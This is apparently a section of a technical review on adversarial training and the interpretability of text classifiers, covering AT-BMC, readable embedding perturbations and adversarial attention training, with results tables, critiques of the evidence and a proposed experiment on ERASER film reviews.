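AT-BMC, a 2021 model that predates REGEX, combines adversarial training with human rationales. Li and colleagues put two outputs on one BERT encoder. One predicts the class, and the other learns from human annotations to label each word as inside or outside the rationale. Another component, boundary matching, learns to pair the first and last words of each annotated passage.

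The adversarial training also has two parts. One adds altered texts in which names, places and numbers are different but the marked words are unchanged. The other shifts word vectors in the manner of FreeLB and SMART. Li and colleagues tested the model on film reviews and on MultiRC, where the classifier decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is right. Averaged over three seeds, the percentages were:

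| Version | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: token F1 | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 | 57.3 |
| Without altered texts | 93.5 | 48.0 | 66.6 | 55.5 |
| Without shifted vectors | 93.6 | 48.1 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| Without either | 93.1 | 47.7 | 63.9 | 54.7 |
| Without boundary matching | 93.8 | 47.4 | 67.2 | 55.7 |

Every version was trained on human rationales, so the first and fourth rows don't differ in whether they used them. Adversarial training added 2.9 points of token F1 on film reviews and 2.6 on MultiRC. These gains are probably real, since the standard deviations between seeds were about 0.3 to 0.6, but they are modest compared with the 9.0 and 7.5 points gained by replacing BERT with the larger RoBERTa.

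It is less clear that robustness produced the gains, because this part of the training nearly doubles the number of marked examples. The altered texts keep their human marks, and there were 1,198 of them for about 1,200 marked film reviews and 24,007 for 24,029 examples in MultiRC. The training is also not adversarial in the usual sense, since the published procedure does not search for changes that mislead the classifier. A control with the same number of extra marked texts, altered in some harmless way, would show how much of the gain comes from having more marked examples.

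The vector shifts may also be too small to matter. Their total length is at most $10^{-5}$, so even a loss gradient of length 1,000 would change the loss by only 0.01. The loss on shifted vectors is therefore nearly equal to the ordinary classification loss, and adding it may work mainly by giving classification more weight in the shared encoder. Li and colleagues report that the full model is much more robust than an ordinary BERT. On 100 film reviews, the PWWS attack succeeded 27% of the time against the full model and 97% of the time against BERT. But they give no such figures for the versions in the ablation, so readers can't check whether the more robust versions also had the better rationales.

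The human marks matter a great deal. Token F1 on film reviews was still above 40 with only 5% of them, but there was no version without any, so the effect of adversarial training alone is unknown.

The larger problem is that AT-BMC's rationales are not attributions. They come from an output trained to select the words people would select, and the class prediction need not depend on those words. In the paper's opening example, a small change to a film review flips a BERT classifier's prediction from positive to negative, while the associated rationale stays the same.

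Human annotations are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues checked 50 of the model's rationales for errors. In 48%, the model had picked small fragments, such as "perfect", that overlapped with the human evidence. A reader who wants a concentrated map might prefer these fragments. In another 24%, the annotators had marked too little. For example, the model selected "it's a very impressive film" and "wonderfully presented story", but the annotators had marked only the first phrase.

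### Perturbations that can be read as words

"Interpretable adversarial training" often refers to something else entirely. Because the shifts in embedding-space training rarely match a word, a developer can't tell what the classifier is learning to resist. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, restrict the directions:

1. For each word in the text, find its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space.
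2. Let $d_k$ be the vector of length 1 that points from the word to neighbour $k$.
3. Allow only shifts of the form $r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$.
4. Set the weights $\alpha_k$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss with respect to them, scaled to a fixed total length.
5. To read the shift, take the neighbour with the largest weight.

Each weight estimates how quickly the loss would rise if the word moved towards that neighbour. Suppose the neighbours of "great" in the toy classifier are "fine" and "dull". The output falls by 2.12 per unit of distance towards "fine" and by 2.23 towards "dull", so the shift is interpreted as a move towards "dull".

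Real shifts behave similarly. In a positive review, Sato and colleagues' method moved "better" towards "worse". In a grammar-checking sentence, it moved "practise" towards "play", the right correction. Unrestricted shifts of the same words were unreadable, and the closest match for "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY".

The restriction did not reduce accuracy on most datasets. On IMDB, the error rate was 7.05% with ordinary training, 6.12% with unrestricted shifts and 6.08% with restricted ones. On Rotten Tomatoes, the rates were 17.36%, 15.84% and 14.24%.

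Barham and Feizi object that the weights can be negative, so a word may move away from a neighbour as well as towards it, and that a sum of several directions is hard to read as one replacement. The restricted shifts were also less natural as measured by a language model, with an average perplexity of 123.9, compared with 122.5 for unrestricted shifts and 117.9 for the original reviews. Barham and Feizi's own method, which chooses one of 15 directions for each word and cancels the smallest 75% of the shifts, lowered perplexity to 119.0. Its accuracy was 93.54%, against 93.58% for each of the other two methods. This difference of 0.04 points is not meaningful, because they kept the best of at least five runs for each model.

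Readable shifts are useful for debugging. Sato and colleagues turned one into an actual text by changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive. Readable shifts also show a danger in adversarial training. When "better" is shifted towards "worse" and the label stays positive, the classifier learns to respond less to a difference that should matter, even if the shift stops short of "worse".

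A readable shift does not make the *attribution* readable. The shift shows which replacement would hurt the prediction most, whereas an attribution measures how much the existing word counted. In the toy example, the shift for "great" reads clearly as "dull", but gradient saliency is still 3 for every word. After training, a user computes saliency or IG as for any other classifier.

Sparse shifts don't imply sparse attributions either. Barham and Feizi's method penalises sensitivity only at the quarter of the words with the largest remaining shifts. If this changes the saliency map at all, it may well lower only the peaks, which would make the map more even. Neither paper includes measurements of attributions.

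### Adversarial training of attention weights

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) apply adversarial shifts to attention instead of word vectors. Their classifier is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and gives each word $t$ a hidden state $h_t$ and a raw attention score. A softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights $a_t$, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum $h_a = \sum_t a_t h_t$. Adversarial training shifts the raw scores in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

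A second version, Attention iAT, builds the shifts from the differences between words' raw scores. It scales each word's list of differences to length 1, so even tiny differences produce a substantial shift. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that this trains the model to separate important words from unimportant ones. But the formula is taken from Sato and colleagues and has the same loophole, because its weights can be negative and a shift may therefore shrink or enlarge a difference.

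"Attention Meets Perturbations" describes the attention in its adversarially trained classifiers as "cleaner", but the evidence that this attention is more concentrated is a few heatmaps. In these, the simpler method, Attention AT, focused more strongly on a few words than Attention iAT did, although Attention iAT was designed to sharpen differences in attention between words. The paper doesn't report a Gini index or entropy, either of which would measure concentration.

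What they did measure is the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and gradient saliency. For the four single-text classification datasets, the averages were:

| Training | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.652 | 0.788 | 0.891 | 0.822 |
| Shifted word vectors | 0.647 | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.813 |
| Word vectors shifted towards neighbours | 0.643 | 0.839 | 0.893 | 0.809 |
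| Random noise on attention | 0.531 | 0.628 | 0.883 | 0.792 |
| Adversarial shifts of attention | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.835 |
| Attention iAT | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.897 | 0.891 |

Attention iAT had the highest correlation on all four classification datasets and all six question-answering and inference tasks. Ordinary embedding-space adversarial training had little effect on the correlation for classification, except on IMDB, but raised it on all six other tasks. The largest increase, from 0.459 to 0.657, came with a rise in accuracy from 45% to 80%, so the model without adversarial training had barely learned that task.

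The table also shows that making the perturbations readable, by restricting the word-vector shifts to directions towards neighbouring words, never changed the correlation by more than 0.004 on any of the ten tasks.

A higher correlation between attention and gradients sounds like evidence that both are right, but in this architecture the two are connected from the start. If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, and $u_t$ is the raw attention score of word $t$, the gradient of the output at that word's hidden state is

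$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t} = a_t \Big[ w + \big(w \cdot (h_t - h_a)\big)\, \nabla_{h_t} u_t \Big]$$

Each word's attention weight scales the gradient at its hidden state, so when one word gets nearly all the attention, the gradient at the other hidden states has to be small. The Pearson correlation will then tend to be high, because it depends mostly on the largest scores. The link is weaker for gradients at the word vectors because the recurrent network mixes neighbouring words. Still, more concentrated attention may partly explain the higher correlations, and they don't show that either list of scores is faithful.

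Their later paper, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, uses perturbations that need no labels and adds large amounts of unlabelled text to the training data. With the version based on attention differences, the correlation rose further, to 0.901 on SST, 0.883 on IMDB and 0.907 on AG's News. Virtual adversarial training of word vectors reached 0.779, 0.853 and 0.831 on the same datasets.

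It is hard to tell whether the adversarial shifts caused these gains. The models also used about five to eight times as much unlabelled text as labelled text, and the table of correlations includes no model that used this extra text without adversarial shifts. Choosing unlabelled sentences that resembled the labelled ones hardly changed prediction performance but markedly raised the correlation, so the choice of data alone can affect the correlation.

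The baseline correlation for SST is also in doubt. The earlier paper reports 0.652 and the later one 0.852, although both report the same F1 score, 79.27. If 0.852 were right, adversarial shifts of attention would not have improved the correlation on SST, and virtual adversarial training of word vectors would have lowered it instead of raising it. A misprint seems likely, but the papers don't show which figure is wrong.

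The later paper also compares attention with human rationales for film reviews, using token F1, AUPRC and similar measures. Attention trained with the difference-based virtual method agreed with the rationales more closely than attention from ordinary training or from adversarial training of word vectors. A BERT pipeline trained on human rationales agreed most closely. The attention models, unlike AT-BMC, were trained without human rationales, so their results are the best evidence that adversarial training can bring a text explanation closer to people's reasons. This evidence covers only attention in a recurrent network on one dataset, and neither paper tests adversarial attention training on BERT.

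### The experiment nobody has run

The image finding concerns the gradient of a network trained on shifted inputs. Its closest counterpart in text would be gradient saliency or IG from a BERT classifier trained with FreeLB or a similar method. There appear to be no published measurements of how concentrated those maps are or how well they agree with human rationales, so the image finding remains untested in text. The positive results on agreement come from a supervised extractor and from attention weights, and readable perturbations concern the training process rather than the map.

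The missing experiment would not be difficult, because the film reviews in ERASER already have human marks. One could train BERT on the reviews' labels alone, with and without adversarial shifts, using several seeds and the same settings. One could then compute the Gini index and AUPRC of both attributions on the same test reviews. It would help to report negated phrases, such as "not nearly as bad as I feared", separately. If the Gini index rose on these phrases while the AUPRC fell, the maps would have become simpler by leaving out part of the reason.
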